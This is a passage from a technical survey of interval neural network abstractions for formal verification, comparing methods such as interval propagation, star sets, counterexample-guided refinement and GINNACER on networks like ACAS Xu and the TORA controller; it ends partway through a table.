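*ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) keeps ordinary star sets and gives uncertain weights their own coefficients. On input 1, the weight [−1, 1] produces a star with centre 0, basis vector 1 and a coefficient in [−1, 1]. Cutting this star at x ≥ 0 restricts the coefficient to [0, 1], which is exact. The interval star could not be cut this way because it had no coefficient to restrict.

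Zubair and colleagues prove that if the input is a single point, their star is exact for the first layer with uncertain weights, before the activation function is applied. In later uncertain layers, unknown weights multiply unknown values, and their method loses precision by replacing these products with a box that contains them.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) includes this method in a general-purpose verifier. They tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits with five hidden layers, allowing each weight in one layer to vary by 0.2% of that layer's weight range. The new method proved that 69 of 100 images keep their classification, compared with 13 for an earlier method. But the running time increases substantially when the uncertain layers are wide or there are several of them. A merged INN can have uncertain weights in every layer, with intervals that cover much of the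 weight range. Neither paper tests the method on merged networks.

### Choosing a method

Interval propagation is the best method to try first, since it takes about as much computation as running the INN twice. Marzari and colleagues warn that it can greatly overestimate the range, but the analyst can stop if the result already proves the requirement.

The table compares the methods on the two small INNs used above, both on input 1.

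| Method | y₁ in the three-output INN | Output of the INN with bias 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Integer program | [0, 2] | [3, 7] |
| Interval stars | [−2, 2] | [3, 7] |
| Lower and upper networks | [0, 2] | [4, 7] |
| Repaired network | [0, 2] | [3, 7] |

If interval propagation is too loose, the integer program is usually the best choice for a merged ReLU network. Merging leaves few neurons, so the program has few 0-or-1 variables. The program can also compare outputs directly. Interval stars are a better choice for a large INN with narrow intervals, as in the ACAS Xu timings. The lower and upper networks are safe to use only when the sign conditions hold. The repaired network is always sound, and the analyst can check it with an existing verifier.

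Splitting weight intervals can tighten the output ranges that over-approximate methods compute. The analyst cuts an interval in half, analyses the two resulting INNs separately, and takes the interval hull of their output ranges. Marzari and colleagues split intervals repeatedly on a very small network. After seven rounds, about 92% of the resulting INNs had outputs provably on the right side of the threshold, and the rest were undecided. Every split doubles the number of cases, so the amount of computation grows quickly. Splitting also can't make the computed range narrower than the INN's true range, so it can't recover precision lost in merging.

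### Checking the range by sampling

The analyst can check the computed range by running the concrete network on many inputs from the input set. Every output must lie in the range. If one doesn't, the abstraction, the range computation or the code contains an error. In the example with four hidden neurons, running the concrete network on input 1 gives 3.75, which shows that the range [4, 7] is incorrect.

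This check can also miss the error. For example, a concrete network with two hidden neurons, incoming weights 1 and 2, outgoing weights 0.5 and −0.5, and output bias 5 has the same INN after merging. On input 1, the concrete network outputs 4.5, which lies inside the incorrect range.

It therefore also helps to sample instantiations of the INN. Here, the instantiation with hidden weight 2 and output weight −1 gives 3, which reveals the error. The samples should include the ends of the weight intervals, because random values inside them rarely produce extreme outputs. For example, the sum of 50 independent weights drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] has a standard deviation of about 4, so random sampling almost never comes close to the maximum of 50.

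Sampling the concrete network also helps show how loose the range is. The network's true maximum lies between the highest sampled output and the computed upper bound. If these are close, a more precise abstraction can't improve the bound much. A large gap can mean that the bound is loose or that the samples missed the highest outputs.

Marzari and colleagues give a formula for the confidence that random sampling provides. After n independent samples, the probability that at least a fraction R of further samples will stay at or below the highest output found is at least 1 − Rⁿ. With 1,378 samples, an analyst can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of further samples will do so. They apply the formula to random instantiations at a fixed input, but it also holds for random inputs to the concrete network. It can't prove safety, because unsafe inputs may be among the remaining 0.5%.

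## How small the abstraction gets and how much precision it loses

An analyst can merge each hidden layer of a network into a single neuron, and the resulting INN is still sound. For an ACAS Xu network, this removes 294 of the 300 hidden neurons. The number of neurons removed is therefore a poor measure of an INN's usefulness. Time saved must be measured separately, because a neuron with interval weights can take longer to analyse than one with fixed weights. The most important measure is how many requirements the analyst can still prove, which depends on how tight the computed ranges are.

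### Why the bounds grow

Merging neurons loses precision because positive and negative contributions no longer cancel, as the nine-weight example showed. The amount lost depends on how the analyst groups the neurons.

Suppose 50 neurons, each with the value 1, feed one target neuron. Half have weight 1 and half have weight −1, so the target receives 0. If the abstraction puts all 50 in one group, the INN's weight is 50 · [−1, 1], and the target can receive anything from −50 to 50.

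Smaller groups don't necessarily help, because only the spread of the weights within each group matters. If the weights are split into 25 pairs, each with one positive and one negative weight, every pair contributes [−2, 2] and the total is [−50, 50], the same as for a single group. But if one group of 25 holds all the positive weights and another holds all the negative ones, the hulls have no width and the INN gives exactly 0.

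In general, if a group A has the abstract value h(A), and the smallest and largest weights in its hull differ by s(A), the group adds

|A| · s(A) · h(A)

to the width of what the target receives. The group sizes always add up to n, the number of neurons in the layer. If all groups have the same value h, the total width is n · h times the average spread, with each group counted by its size. Finer groups can reduce the spread, but they don't change n.

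The same cancellation of group sizes happens in the upper bound. Suppose every neuron in a layer can reach the value H, the layer has n/g groups of g neurons, and each hull has the upper end m. Each scaled weight then goes up to g · m, so the next abstract neuron can reach

(n/g) · (g · m) · H = n · m · H,

ignoring its bias. The bound grows by a factor of n · m, whatever the group size. With 50 neurons per layer and m = 1, it grows 50-fold at each layer and about 1.6 × 10¹⁰-fold over six layers.

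This bound equals the output of the network with all weights equal to 1, from the section on merging, so it is exact for that network. But a network with weights spread evenly between −1 and 1 can have almost the same bound, even though its true outputs are far smaller.

Sorting neurons by the sign of their weights worked above because there was only one target neuron. With two targets, a source neuron can have four combinations of signs, and with six it can have 64, more than the layer has neurons. A hidden layer of ACAS Xu usually feeds 50 targets. Unless training has produced neurons that resemble each other, almost any group will have weights of both signs to at least one target.

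### How much smaller groups help

A simple model shows how the bound depends on group size. Take hidden layers of 50 neurons, with no biases and with weights drawn independently and uniformly from between −1 and 1. If both layers have groups of g neurons, each hull covers g² weights, and the average upper end follows from the formula for the largest of g² random numbers. (A negative upper end counts as zero here, because the incoming values can be as low as zero.)

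| Neurons per group | Average upper end of the hull | Growth of the upper bound per layer | Growth over five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 0.25 | 12.5 | 3.1 × 10⁵ |
| 2 | 0.61 | 30.6 | 2.7 × 10⁷ |
| 5 | 0.92 | 46.2 | 2.1 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | 0.98 | 49.0 | 2.8 × 10⁸ |
| 50 | 1.00 | 50.0 | 3.1 × 10⁸ |

With interval propagation, merging neurons in pairs makes the bound about 90 times looser over five layers. Merging everything into one neuron per layer makes it only another 12 times looser. In this model, the first merge loses most of the precision, and merging beyond groups of five loses little more.

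The actual values grow much more slowly. In the same random network, the typical size of a neuron's value grows by a factor of √(50/6), or about 2.9, per layer, and so by a factor of about 200 over five layers. The highest value over a large input set would be greater, but it seems very unlikely to approach 10⁸.

The first row of the table, interval propagation through the concrete network, is a fast baseline that any INN should improve on. An exact analysis of the INN could in principle be tighter, because it tracks relations between neurons that interval propagation ignores. But once the groups are large, nearly every weight interval has a positive upper end, and a single instantiation can pick every upper end at once. The only relation that still lowers the upper bound is that all first-layer neurons receive the same input. This can help only at the first layer, while merging loses precision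 at every layer. For networks like the random ones in the model, interval propagation through the original network would therefore usually give a tighter upper bound than a heavily merged INN, and do so faster.

### A few large weights

Trained weights are not uniform, and smaller groups help more when a layer has a few unusually large weights. Suppose all weights between two layers of 50 neurons are 0.1, except one weight of 5, and every source neuron can reach the value 1. One target neuron can then receive up to 9.9, and the other 49 can receive up to 5 each.

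If each layer becomes one group, the large weight sets the upper end of the only hull, and the merged target can receive up to 50 · 5 = 250. With groups of five, the large weight affects only one pair of groups. The target group in that pair can receive up to 9 · 0.5 + 5 · 5 = 29.5, and the other nine target groups still receive exactly 5.

### Choosing similar neurons

The loss of precision depends on the spread within groups, so merging similar neurons should reduce it. *An Abstraction Neural Network Generator for Efficient Formal Verification*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, uses a distance between neurons to decide which to merge. *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (2025) bases its method on similarity measures.

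The gain from such a choice depends on how redundant the network is. A neuron between two layers of 50 has 50 incoming and 50 outgoing weights, so two neurons have to agree on 100 numbers to merge without loss. If the weights are random numbers between −1 and 1, two neurons differ by about 0.67 per weight on average. Even the most similar of the 1,225 possible pairs in a layer differs by about 0.5 per weight, because an average over 100 weights varies little from pair to pair. A clever partition therefore has no similar neurons to merge in such a network, but it could make a large difference in one with many near-duplicates.

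### Activation functions with a ceiling

The growth from layer to layer occurs with ReLU because its output has no upper bound. A sigmoid neuron never outputs more than 1. If the last hidden layer has 50 sigmoid neurons with outgoing weights of at most 1, together they can add at most 50 to an output, no matter how many layers come before. The same limit holds with the INN's scaled weights, because the group sizes add up to 50.

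However, this limit follows from the last layer's weights alone. If earlier merges have widened every hidden neuron's interval to almost [0, 1], the INN's output range is barely narrower than the limit. An abstraction of a sigmoid or tanh network is useful only if its output range is clearly narrower.

The separate rule for tanh has the same limit. It adds up the absolute outgoing weights, so its output range can't be wider than the trivial one. Meyer says this kind of reduction trades more conservative results for shorter verification time, but gives no measurements of either. Two of the group's papers, Boudardara and colleagues (2022) and *A Sound Abstraction Method Towards Efficient Neural Networks Verification* (Boudardara, Boussif and Ghazel, 2023), also aim to reduce the computation verification needs through abstraction.

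### The 2019 experiment

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal measured the trade-off between size and precision on one ACAS Xu network and report that several others behaved similarly. They randomly grouped the neurons into 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 abstract neurons and repeated each size 30 times. These numbers must be per layer, since a network with six hidden layers can't have only 2 or 4 hidden neurons. The INNs therefore had 12 to 192 hidden neurons, compared with 300 in the original.

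Three steps were timed for each INN: building it, writing down the integer program and solving the program with Gurobi. Solving took most of the total time, and the solving time rose drastically beyond a certain size.

The upper bound, by contrast, fell steeply over the first few increases in size and kept falling after that. The lower bound was 0 in every run, which is uninformative because the program can't return anything lower.

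The steep early fall doesn't match the random-weight model above, in which going from 2 to 4 abstract neurons would hardly change the bound. A few large weights could explain the difference, since each finer partition would confine them to smaller groups. Lal and Prabhakar's ACAS Xu bounds, covered in the next section, also fall by several orders of magnitude as the groups shrink from eight neurons to two. Neither paper examines the weights, so this explanation is a guess.

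With 2 abstract neurons per layer, the highest upper bound among the 30 runs was about twice the lowest. The partition therefore matters, but its effect per layer is modest, since six layers that each add 12% double a bound. The 30 runs covered a tiny share of the possible partitions, because even one layer of 50 neurons can be divided into two groups in more than 10¹⁴ ways. The best partition could be much better than any tried in these runs.

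The experiment can't show how loose the bounds were. Gurobi never finished on the original network, so there was no exact range to compare them with, and Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal compare the bounds only with each other. Sampling the original network's outputs would have given a rough idea of the looseness, and interval propagation through the same network would have given a second upper bound with almost no extra computation.

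### What the reviewers asked for

The conference reviewers of Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's paper noticed several of these gaps. The first asked for a comparison of different partitioning schemes, including their running times, and for a measure of over-approximation that would allow a comparison with an earlier method. The second strongly favoured accepting the paper but asked how the method would perform on networks of realistic size, and wanted a clearer account of the choices left to the user, such as the partition. The third liked the theory but objected that there was only one experiment, on a "rather toy" network, and no comparison with other methods, and concluded that it was impossible to judge the method's usefulness.

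In their reply, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal described the experiment as a proof of concept on a well-known example. They agreed that more extensive experiments were needed to understand how the method scales, and expected the method to need several heuristics to handle networks of real-world size. They had used random partitions to highlight the need for better ones, which they planned to look for by analysing counterexamples from each abstraction.

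They argued that the paper already contained the missing comparison, because the integer program finished with abstraction and did not finish without it. Abstraction did better on running time, but the two programs compute different things. The program for the original network would have returned the network's exact range, while the program for the INN returned a bound that might be far too high. A fairer test would fix a requirement, such as a threshold on a score, and measure how long each method takes to prove it. A method that quickly returns a bound too loose to prove the requirement would fail this test.

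### An independent test on larger networks

Manino and colleagues later supplied some of the missing measurements while testing their own abstraction method. They implemented the 2019 construction with random merges and applied it to four networks:

- one of the ACAS Xu networks;
- a classifier of handwritten digits with six layers of 256 neurons;
- a network that processes the sounds of industrial machinery, with eight layers of 128 neurons and one of 8;
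- the last 16 layers of a network that detects people in images, which have about 61,000 neurons.

Manino and colleagues gave each INN about as many neurons per layer as their own method used. They chose a centre point, sampled 10,000 inputs at a given distance from it, and recorded each method's largest over-approximation margin. The INNs' margins were "extremely large", as were those of another method that merges neurons and is valid for all inputs. The margins of their own method were smaller by several orders of magnitude.

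Their test isolates the effect of the abstraction better than the 2019 experiment does. Each margin is measured on a single input, whose exact output is easy to compute, so the size of the input set doesn't affect it. But they evaluated the INNs with interval arithmetic, which may account for some of the margin in layers where they merged few neurons.

They also measured how long it takes to evaluate each abstraction on one input.

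| Network | Original | INN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.0001 s | 0.0008 s | 8 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.005 s | 0.067 s | 14 |
| Machine sounds | 0.006 s | 0.059 s | 11 |
| People in images | 0.013 s | 0.246 s | 20 |

The INNs had fewer neurons but took 8 to 20 times as long to evaluate, partly because a program has to compute a lower and an upper bound for each neuron instead of a single value. Manino and colleagues warn that the measurements are noisy and they had not optimised their code for this task, so the exact ratios are not reliable.

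These timings are consistent with the 2019 results. Removing neurons can save a verifier a lot of solving time, even if each evaluation takes longer, because it leaves fewer ReLUs that could be either active or inactive. But an INN would not help someone who wants to run the small network in place of the large one, for example to save power on a device.

### A controller in a feedback loop

Lal and Prabhakar tested INNs on a controller whose output affects its own later inputs. The system, called TORA, is a cart that moves back and forth, with a rotating actuator to steady it. Four numbers x₁ to x₄ describe its state. At each step, a neural network reads the state and produces a control value u, and the state changes as follows:

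- the new x₁ is the old x₂;
- the new x₂ is the old x₃ minus the old x₁;
- the new x₃ is the old x₄;
- the new x₄ is u.

The network has three hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Lal and Prabhakar reduced each layer to 7 neurons in one INN and to 13 in another. They then computed the range of x₄ after several steps. The times are averages for one pass through the loop.

| Steps | Original, 100 neurons per layer | INN, 7 neurons per layer | INN, 13 neurons per layer |
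|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [2.64, 2.84] in 13.73 s | [6.0, 3.11 × 10⁷] in 0.11 s | [5.0, 6.8 × 10⁶] in 0.23 s |
| 4 | [3.25, 3.38] in 19.67 s | [0, 2.28 × 10¹⁴] in 0.47 s | [0, 1.06 × 10¹³] in 2.21 s |
| 6 | [2.80, 2.94] in 16.86 s | [0, 1.67 × 10²¹] in 0.96 s | [0, 1.66 × 10¹⁹] in 3.42 s |
| 8 | [3.64, 2.84] in 14.29 s | [0, 7.79 × 10²⁰] in 1.46 s | [0, 1.23 × 10¹⁸] in 4.20 s |

At least one of the analyses in the first row is unsound. Sound analyses of the original network and an INN must both produce ranges that contain the true values of x₄, so the ranges must overlap. But after two steps, the original's range ends at 2.84 and the INNs' ranges start at 5 or 6. The likely cause is the method of lower and upper networks, which can return lower bounds that are too high, as the previous section showed.

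The INNs' ranges after four and six steps contain the original's. But the analysis computes each step from the previous step's set of states, and the set after two steps had already missed the true states. The later ranges may therefore be correct, but the calculation doesn't prove it.

In the last row, the paper prints the original network's range with the larger number first, and the INNs' upper bounds are lower than they were two steps earlier, which breaks an otherwise regular pattern.

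### How feedback compounds the loss

In the first three rows, the upper bound with 7 neurons per layer grows about 7.3 million-fold from two steps to four and by the same factor from four to six, or about 2,700-fold per step. With 13 neurons per layer, it grows about 1,250-fold per step. The original network's ranges stay between 0.13 and 0.20 wide and don't grow.

A feedback loop would be expected to produce such growth. After one step, the INN's wide output range becomes the range of x₄. At the next step, the INN takes x₄ as an input, multiplies the upper end of its range by large weights at every layer, and returns a still wider range. Meanwhile, the first wide range moves to x₃, then x₂ and finally x₁, so after four steps all of the network's inputs have wide ranges. If the INN multiplies the bound by a factor G on each pass, the bound after k steps is roughly Gᵏ times the initial one.

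The real controller can keep the state within a narrow range by reacting to it. The INN loses this connection between state and reaction because its weights can take different values at every step. Its possible behaviours therefore include responding to each large state with the largest possible push. For a single decision, an analyst may accept a bound that is 10 times too high. If the error grows by the same factor at each step of a loop, the bound could be a million times too high after six steps.

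The lost precision also reduces the time saved. After two steps, the smaller INN was about 125 times faster per pass than the original, but after eight steps it was only 10 times faster. The larger INN went from 60 times faster to 3 times faster. Lal and Prabhakar attribute the rising times to the growing number of star sets. Wide ranges make these sets split more often, so a coarse abstraction can add computation.

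Analyzing the original network would prove in under half a minute that x₄ stays below 10 for the first two steps. The smaller INN, with 7 neurons per layer, has 93% fewer hidden neurons and takes about a fifth of a second to analyze, but its upper bound on x₄ is 31 million. Using 13 neurons per layer cuts this bound by a factor of 4.6 and doubles the time, but the bound is still too high to prove that x₄ stays below 10.

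## Refining an abstraction that is too loose

When an INN's bound is too high to prove a requirement, an analyst can refine the INN by splitting some of its abstract neurons into smaller groups, then try again. The increase from 7 to 13 neurons per layer in the TORA experiment is one example. The result depends heavily on which neurons the analyst separates, and the published work on INNs contains little guidance on that choice.

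### Why splitting never loosens the annotated INN

Suppose an analyst splits some groups of a partition P to get a finer partition Q. On every input, the annotated INN for P (the version that stores group sizes on the neurons) can produce every output that the INN for Q can. The output range for Q therefore lies inside the output range for P.

This holds because building the INN for Q and then merging its neurons further gives the INN for P, and merging the neurons of an INN never removes an output. The first is true because the order of merging doesn't matter, as Lal and Prabhakar show. The soundness proof for concrete networks also proves the second if each neuron's value is weighted by the number of original neurons it represents. The weights that the proof needs are then averages of weights from Q's intervals, and P's intervals contain all of these averages. As before, the argument covers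 ReLU and sigmoid but not tanh.

With scaled weights, splitting can make the result worse. Take three hidden neurons with value 1 and outgoing weights 1, 1 and 10, so their true total is 12. Merging the first two and then adding the third gives the weight [4, 20], as in the section on merging. If the analyst then separates the first neuron from the other two and rebuilds the weights from the concrete network, the total is 1 + 2 · [1, 10] = [3, 21], which is wider at both ends. With the annotated INN, the same split narrows the total from [3, 30] to [3, 21].

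The guarantee applies to the INN's exact range. It also holds for ranges computed by interval propagation, because each interval in the finer INN lies inside the corresponding one in the coarser INN. But a solver that runs out of time may return a worse bound for the finer INN, which has more neurons and so more cases to search.

### Why refinement ends, and what it can cost

Every split adds at least one neuron. When each group has only one member, every interval contains a single number and every stored size is 1, so the INN is the concrete network. For ACAS Xu, refining an INN with one neuron per hidden layer into the concrete network takes at most 294 splits. If the analyst then applies an exact method to the concrete network, refinement always ends with a definite answer.

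By then, however, the analyst has spent time on every failed attempt as well as on analyzing the original network. If each analysis takes time proportional to the number of hidden neurons, and each round adds one neuron, going from 6 neurons to 300 takes about 150 times as long as the last round alone. If each added neuron doubled the time instead, the earlier rounds together would take only about as long as the last one. In either case, verifying the original network directly would have been faster.

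The last refinement rounds are especially wasteful because an INN with 290 neurons has almost as many ReLUs as the original network, and its interval weights make the analysis harder.

Splitting many groups at once limits the time wasted on earlier rounds. If each round at least doubles the number of neurons, and the time per round grows at least in proportion to that number, all the earlier rounds together take no longer than the last one. An analyst can also set a size limit for the INN, such as half the size of the original network, and switch to an ordinary verifier on the concrete network when the INN reaches it.

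### An example with four hidden neurons

A network has one input x between 0 and 1, four hidden ReLU neurons and one output, with no biases. The hidden neurons have incoming weights 1, 1.1, 2 and 2.2 and outgoing weights 1, 1, −1 and −1. All four are active for positive inputs, so the output is (1 + 1.1 − 2 − 2.2)x = −2.1x, and its true range is [−2.1, 0].

If the analyst merges all four, the incoming weight is [1, 2.2] and the total outgoing weight is 4 · [−1, 1] = [−4, 4]. The output can then range from −8.8 to 8.8. The table shows the results for other partitions, using an exact analysis of each INN.

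| Groups | Hidden neurons in the INN | Output range |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 1 | [−8.8, 8.8] |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 2 | [−8.4, 8.4] |
| 1 with 3, 2 and 4 unmerged | 3 | [−5.1, 2.9] |
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 2 | [−2.4, 0] |
| No merging | 4 | [−2.1, 0] |

Pairing the first neuron with the second and the third with the fourth gives nearly the true range. The outgoing weights within each pair are equal, so the INN uses exactly 2 and −2, and only the small differences between the incoming weights widen the range. The output lies between (2 · 1 − 2 · 2.2)x = −2.4x and (2 · 1.1 − 2 · 2)x = −1.8x.

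Pairing the first neuron with the third and the second with the fourth puts a positive and a negative outgoing weight in each group. Both hulls are still [−1, 1], so the split barely tightens the abstraction. Splitting one of these pairs again gives an INN with three neurons, which is still much looser than the good INN with two.

The three-neuron partition doesn't contradict the guarantee, because it doesn't refine the good pairing. It merges neurons 1 and 3, which the good pairing keeps apart. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), which uses a different abstraction to explain a network's decisions, also notes that keeping more neurons doesn't by itself give a smaller output set. It restricts the new merges to neurons that the coarser network had already merged.

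### Letting a counterexample choose the split

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) uses a failed proof to decide what to split. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes it as a common technique in model checking, the automated checking of hardware and software designs, that researchers have more recently applied to neural networks. For an INN, the loop would work as follows:

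1. Build an INN from a coarse partition and look for an output that violates the requirement.
2. If the INN has none, stop. The concrete network is safe.
3. Otherwise, take the input that led to the violation and run the concrete network on it.
4. If the concrete network's output also violates the requirement, stop. The violation is real.
5. If not, the counterexample is spurious. Compare the two networks' values on this input, split a group that helped cause the difference, and return to step 1.

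The integer program suits step 1 because its solution includes the input and the value of every abstract neuron. Interval propagation returns only ranges, so the analyst would have to find a suitable input in another way.

Suppose we require the four-neuron network's output to stay below 1. With all neurons merged, the solver can return a counterexample with input x = 1, hidden value 2.2 and output 8.8. The concrete network outputs −2.1 on the same input, so the counterexample is spurious.

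To find the cause, the analyst can compare the abstract neuron's value with the mean of its group's concrete values, which is its value in Sotoudeh and Thakur's proof. If the abstract value is outside the range of the concrete values, some of the error comes from the neuron's incoming weights or from earlier layers.

The outgoing weights can cause an error too. Suppose the counterexample gives a group the value ĥ and the outgoing weight ŵ, while the concrete group has the mean m and contributes c · m. The excess is

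ŵ · ĥ − c · m = (ŵ − c) · m + ŵ · (ĥ − m).

The first term on the right comes from choosing the wrong outgoing weight, and the second from having the wrong value. In the example, ŵ = 4, ĥ = 2.2 and m = 1.575. The concrete contribution is −2.1, so c is about −1.33. The total excess is 10.9, of which 8.4 comes from the outgoing weight and 2.5 from the value. This suggests separating the neurons with outgoing weight 1 from those with −1. Doing so gives the range [−2.4, 0] and proves the requirement in one step.

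Splitting by hidden values alone would also have worked here, because the neurons with similar values happen to have equal outgoing weights. But if the incoming weights are 1, 2, 1.1 and 2.2 instead, grouping neurons with similar values gives an output interval of [−6.6, 6.6], while grouping those with equal outgoing weights gives [−2.4, 1.8]. Only the second partition proves that the output stays below 2.

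*Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) describes an abstraction that replaces neurons with linear combinations of others. Refining it similarly requires choosing which neuron to restore. One of the paper's rules chooses based on the difference between a neuron's original and abstract values. Another also takes the network's gradient into account, so a difference counts for more if it strongly affects the output.

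A wide interval is not always the main source of error either. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) shows this for verifiers that keep every neuron and bound each ReLU with straight lines. In its example, one neuron's sum ranges from −2 to 18 and is 8 at the counterexample, while another's ranges from −4 to 4 and is 0 at the counterexample. The upper line exceeds the true ReLU value by 1 for the first neuron and by 2 for the second, so fixing the neuron with the narrower interval removes more of the error. On image classifiers, choosing neurons this way left fewer cases to check and took less verification time than established rules did.

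One split may not remove a counterexample. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) acknowledges this for its own method, and it also happens with INNs. With the bad pairing in the four-neuron example, the output can still reach 8.4 at x = 1. Before calling the solver again, an analyst could run interval propagation on the refined INN at the counterexample. If the resulting range still violates the requirement, more splitting is probably worthwhile. This check takes very little computation and can save a full solver run that would return the same input.

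### What researchers have implemented for INNs

INN researchers have implemented the construction and several ways to compute output ranges. Lal and Prabhakar also compared successively finer partitions, but fixed the group sizes in advance and didn't use counterexamples to choose the splits.

The full counterexample loop for INNs has remained a proposal. A US National Science Foundation project at Kansas State University, which ran from October 2020 to September 2024, set out to combine INNs with CEGAR, according to its project page, CPS-VO's *SHF*. Lal and Prabhakar's 2023 paper, which the same grant helped fund, still lists CEGAR as future work. For abstractions with fixed weights, *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) already refines by splitting groups in response to spurious counterexamples. (The next section compares such methods with INNs.)

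### Three levels of refinement on ACAS Xu

Lal and Prabhakar tested refinement on four ACAS Xu networks. They merged neurons in groups of eight, then four, then two. For each INN, they computed an upper bound on the score for "clear of conflict".

| Network | Groups of 8 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 2.97 × 10¹⁵ in 1.20 s | 7.67 × 10¹³ in 1.98 s | 3.26 × 10¹¹ in 3.78 s |
| N2 | 2.87 × 10¹⁴ in 1.19 s | 1.03 × 10¹³ in 2.03 s | 1.54 × 10¹¹ in 3.71 s |
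| N3 | 1.09 × 10¹⁵ in 1.17 s | 4.19 × 10¹³ in 2.02 s | 2.99 × 10¹¹ in 5.62 s |
| N4 | 1.49 × 10¹⁴ in 1.16 s | 4.62 × 10¹² in 2.02 s | 3.92 × 10¹⁰ in 3.74 s |

The bound for N1 fell by a factor of about 39 in the first refinement and 235 in the second, while the run time roughly tripled overall. The two earlier runs together took 3.18 seconds, less than the final run, so starting with a coarse INN didn't add much time.

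The requirement was that the score stays below 10¹². This could be proved for none of the four networks with groups of four, and for all four with pairs. Lal and Prabhakar take the requirement from Katz and colleagues, but the standard threshold there is 1,500, so the experiment's threshold is about 670 million times higher. Even the lowest bound in the table, for N4, is about 26 million times the standard threshold, so none of the bounds proves the standard requirement.

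The proofs also depend on the method of lower and upper networks, whose theorem is false, so the paper doesn't establish the upper bounds, though they may be correct. The paper also gives no time or bound for the original ACAS Xu networks. Interval propagation through an original network might have proved the same 10¹² threshold, in which case using the INN would have had no benefit.

The table shows that refinement can lower a bound by a factor of several thousand with a modest increase in size. After the last step, each INN still has half as many hidden neurons as the original network. The only step left in this sequence is to undo the remaining merges, which restores the original network.

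### GINNACER: exact at a chosen input

Manino and colleagues deal with looseness when they build the abstraction. Their method, GINNACER (Global Interval Neural Network Abstractions with Center-Exact Reconstruction), gives the exact output at one chosen input, called the centre, and correct bounds on all other inputs. It reduces the number of ReLUs in each layer as follows:

1. Run the concrete network on the centre and record which ReLUs are active.
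2. Rewrite each active neuron using the identity ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z. This changes nothing about the network's output, but every ReLU that remains now outputs 0 at the centre.
3. For the lower bound on each neuron, replace its remaining ReLU with 0, since a ReLU never outputs less than that.
4. For the upper bound, let a group of neurons share one ReLU. Its incoming weights and bias are the largest in the group, so for non-negative incoming values its sum is at least as large as every member's.
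5. Accept a group only if this shared sum is zero or negative at the centre.

At the centre, the shared ReLU outputs 0 and the two bounds agree. This holds in every layer, so the final output is exact there. Unlike an INN, the abstraction keeps a separate linear part for each neuron that is active at the centre, so positive and negative contributions from these parts can still cancel.

For example, the toy network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|. With the centre at x = 1, only the first neuron is active, and step 2 rewrites it as ReLU(−x) + x. Both neurons now contain ReLU(−x), so they can share it without loss. Replacing ReLU(−x) with 0 gives the lower bound x, and keeping it gives the upper bound 2 · ReLU(−x) + x, which equals |x|.

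| Input | True output | GINNACER with centre 1 | INN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | [1, 1] | [0, 2] |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | [0.5, 0.5] | [0, 1] |
| −1 | 1 | [−1, 1] | [0, 2] |

GINNACER is exact here for all positive inputs, not just at the centre. On negative inputs, its lower bound is below zero, even though a sum of ReLUs is never negative. Raising each neuron's lower bound to at least zero would be sound, but it would bring back ReLUs that the method is meant to remove.

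### How well GINNACER works

In the comparison from the previous section, GINNACER's over-approximation margins were several orders of magnitude smaller than those of INNs. Manino and colleagues also compared GINNACER with FastLin, a method that computes linear bounds for a small region of inputs. GINNACER's margins were similar to FastLin's overall and smaller near the centre. FastLin was better for inputs far from the centre on the network that detects people in images. However, they recomputed FastLin's bounds for every distance and used the same GINNACER abstraction throughout.

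GINNACER took about as long to evaluate as an INN on ACAS Xu and less time on the larger networks:

| Network | Original | GINNACER | INN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.0001 s | 0.0008 s | 0.0008 s |
| Handwritten digits | 0.005 s | 0.021 s | 0.067 s |
| Machine sounds | 0.006 s | 0.027 s | 0.059 s |
| People in images | 0.013 s | 0.014 s | 0.246 s |

These are the same noisy measurements as before, so only the large differences mean much. Building a GINNACER abstraction was slower than building an INN, because the program tests whether it may merge pairs of groups. It accepts any valid merge. Searching for the most similar neurons instead would take longer.

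Manino and colleagues measured how many ReLUs the method removes with different centres. They used the centres of ten safety requirements for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, and 1,000 inputs for each of the other three networks. The share of ReLUs that remained varied greatly between networks, layers and centres. Layers that feed a much smaller layer seemed harder to reduce. One example is the last hidden layer of the ACAS Xu networks, where 50 neurons feed 5 outputs. The people detector allowed larger reductions, perhaps because each of its neurons receives only a few inputs.

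Unlike an INN, GINNACER can't always merge a whole layer into one neuron, because of the condition in step 5. Leaving the first few layers unmerged makes the margins smaller, so here too an analyst can gain precision by accepting a larger network. But the margins are small only near the centre, and the method currently handles only ReLU networks.

Negative inputs can also cancel out the reduction in network size. To make all incoming values non-negative, GINNACER replaces each input x with ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The machine-sound network has 640 inputs, so this adds 1,280 ReLUs to a network that has only 1,032. If the inputs have known limits, the analyst can avoid the extra ReLUs by shifting the inputs to be non-negative or leaving the first layer unmerged.

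Manino and colleagues measured margins at individual inputs and didn't use GINNACER to prove safety requirements. They suggest using it in a counterexample loop. Because a GINNACER abstraction is exact at its centre, an analyst who finds a spurious counterexample could rule it out immediately by building an abstraction centred on that input. The INN and the GINNACER abstraction both contain the concrete output, so a solver could require an output to lie within both. However, the next counterexample might lie elsewhere and need another centre, and each new centre adds constraints to the problem.

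### Splitting the inputs instead

An analyst can also divide the input set into smaller pieces, analyse each one separately and take the interval hull of the results. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) illustrates this with a function of two inputs, dividing a square of inputs into 1,024 pieces.

Like splitting weight intervals, this can't recover precision lost in merging. The table below shows interval propagation on the four-neuron example, with the inputs from 0 to 1 divided into equal pieces.

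| Number of pieces | INN with one group | INN with the good pairs | Concrete network |
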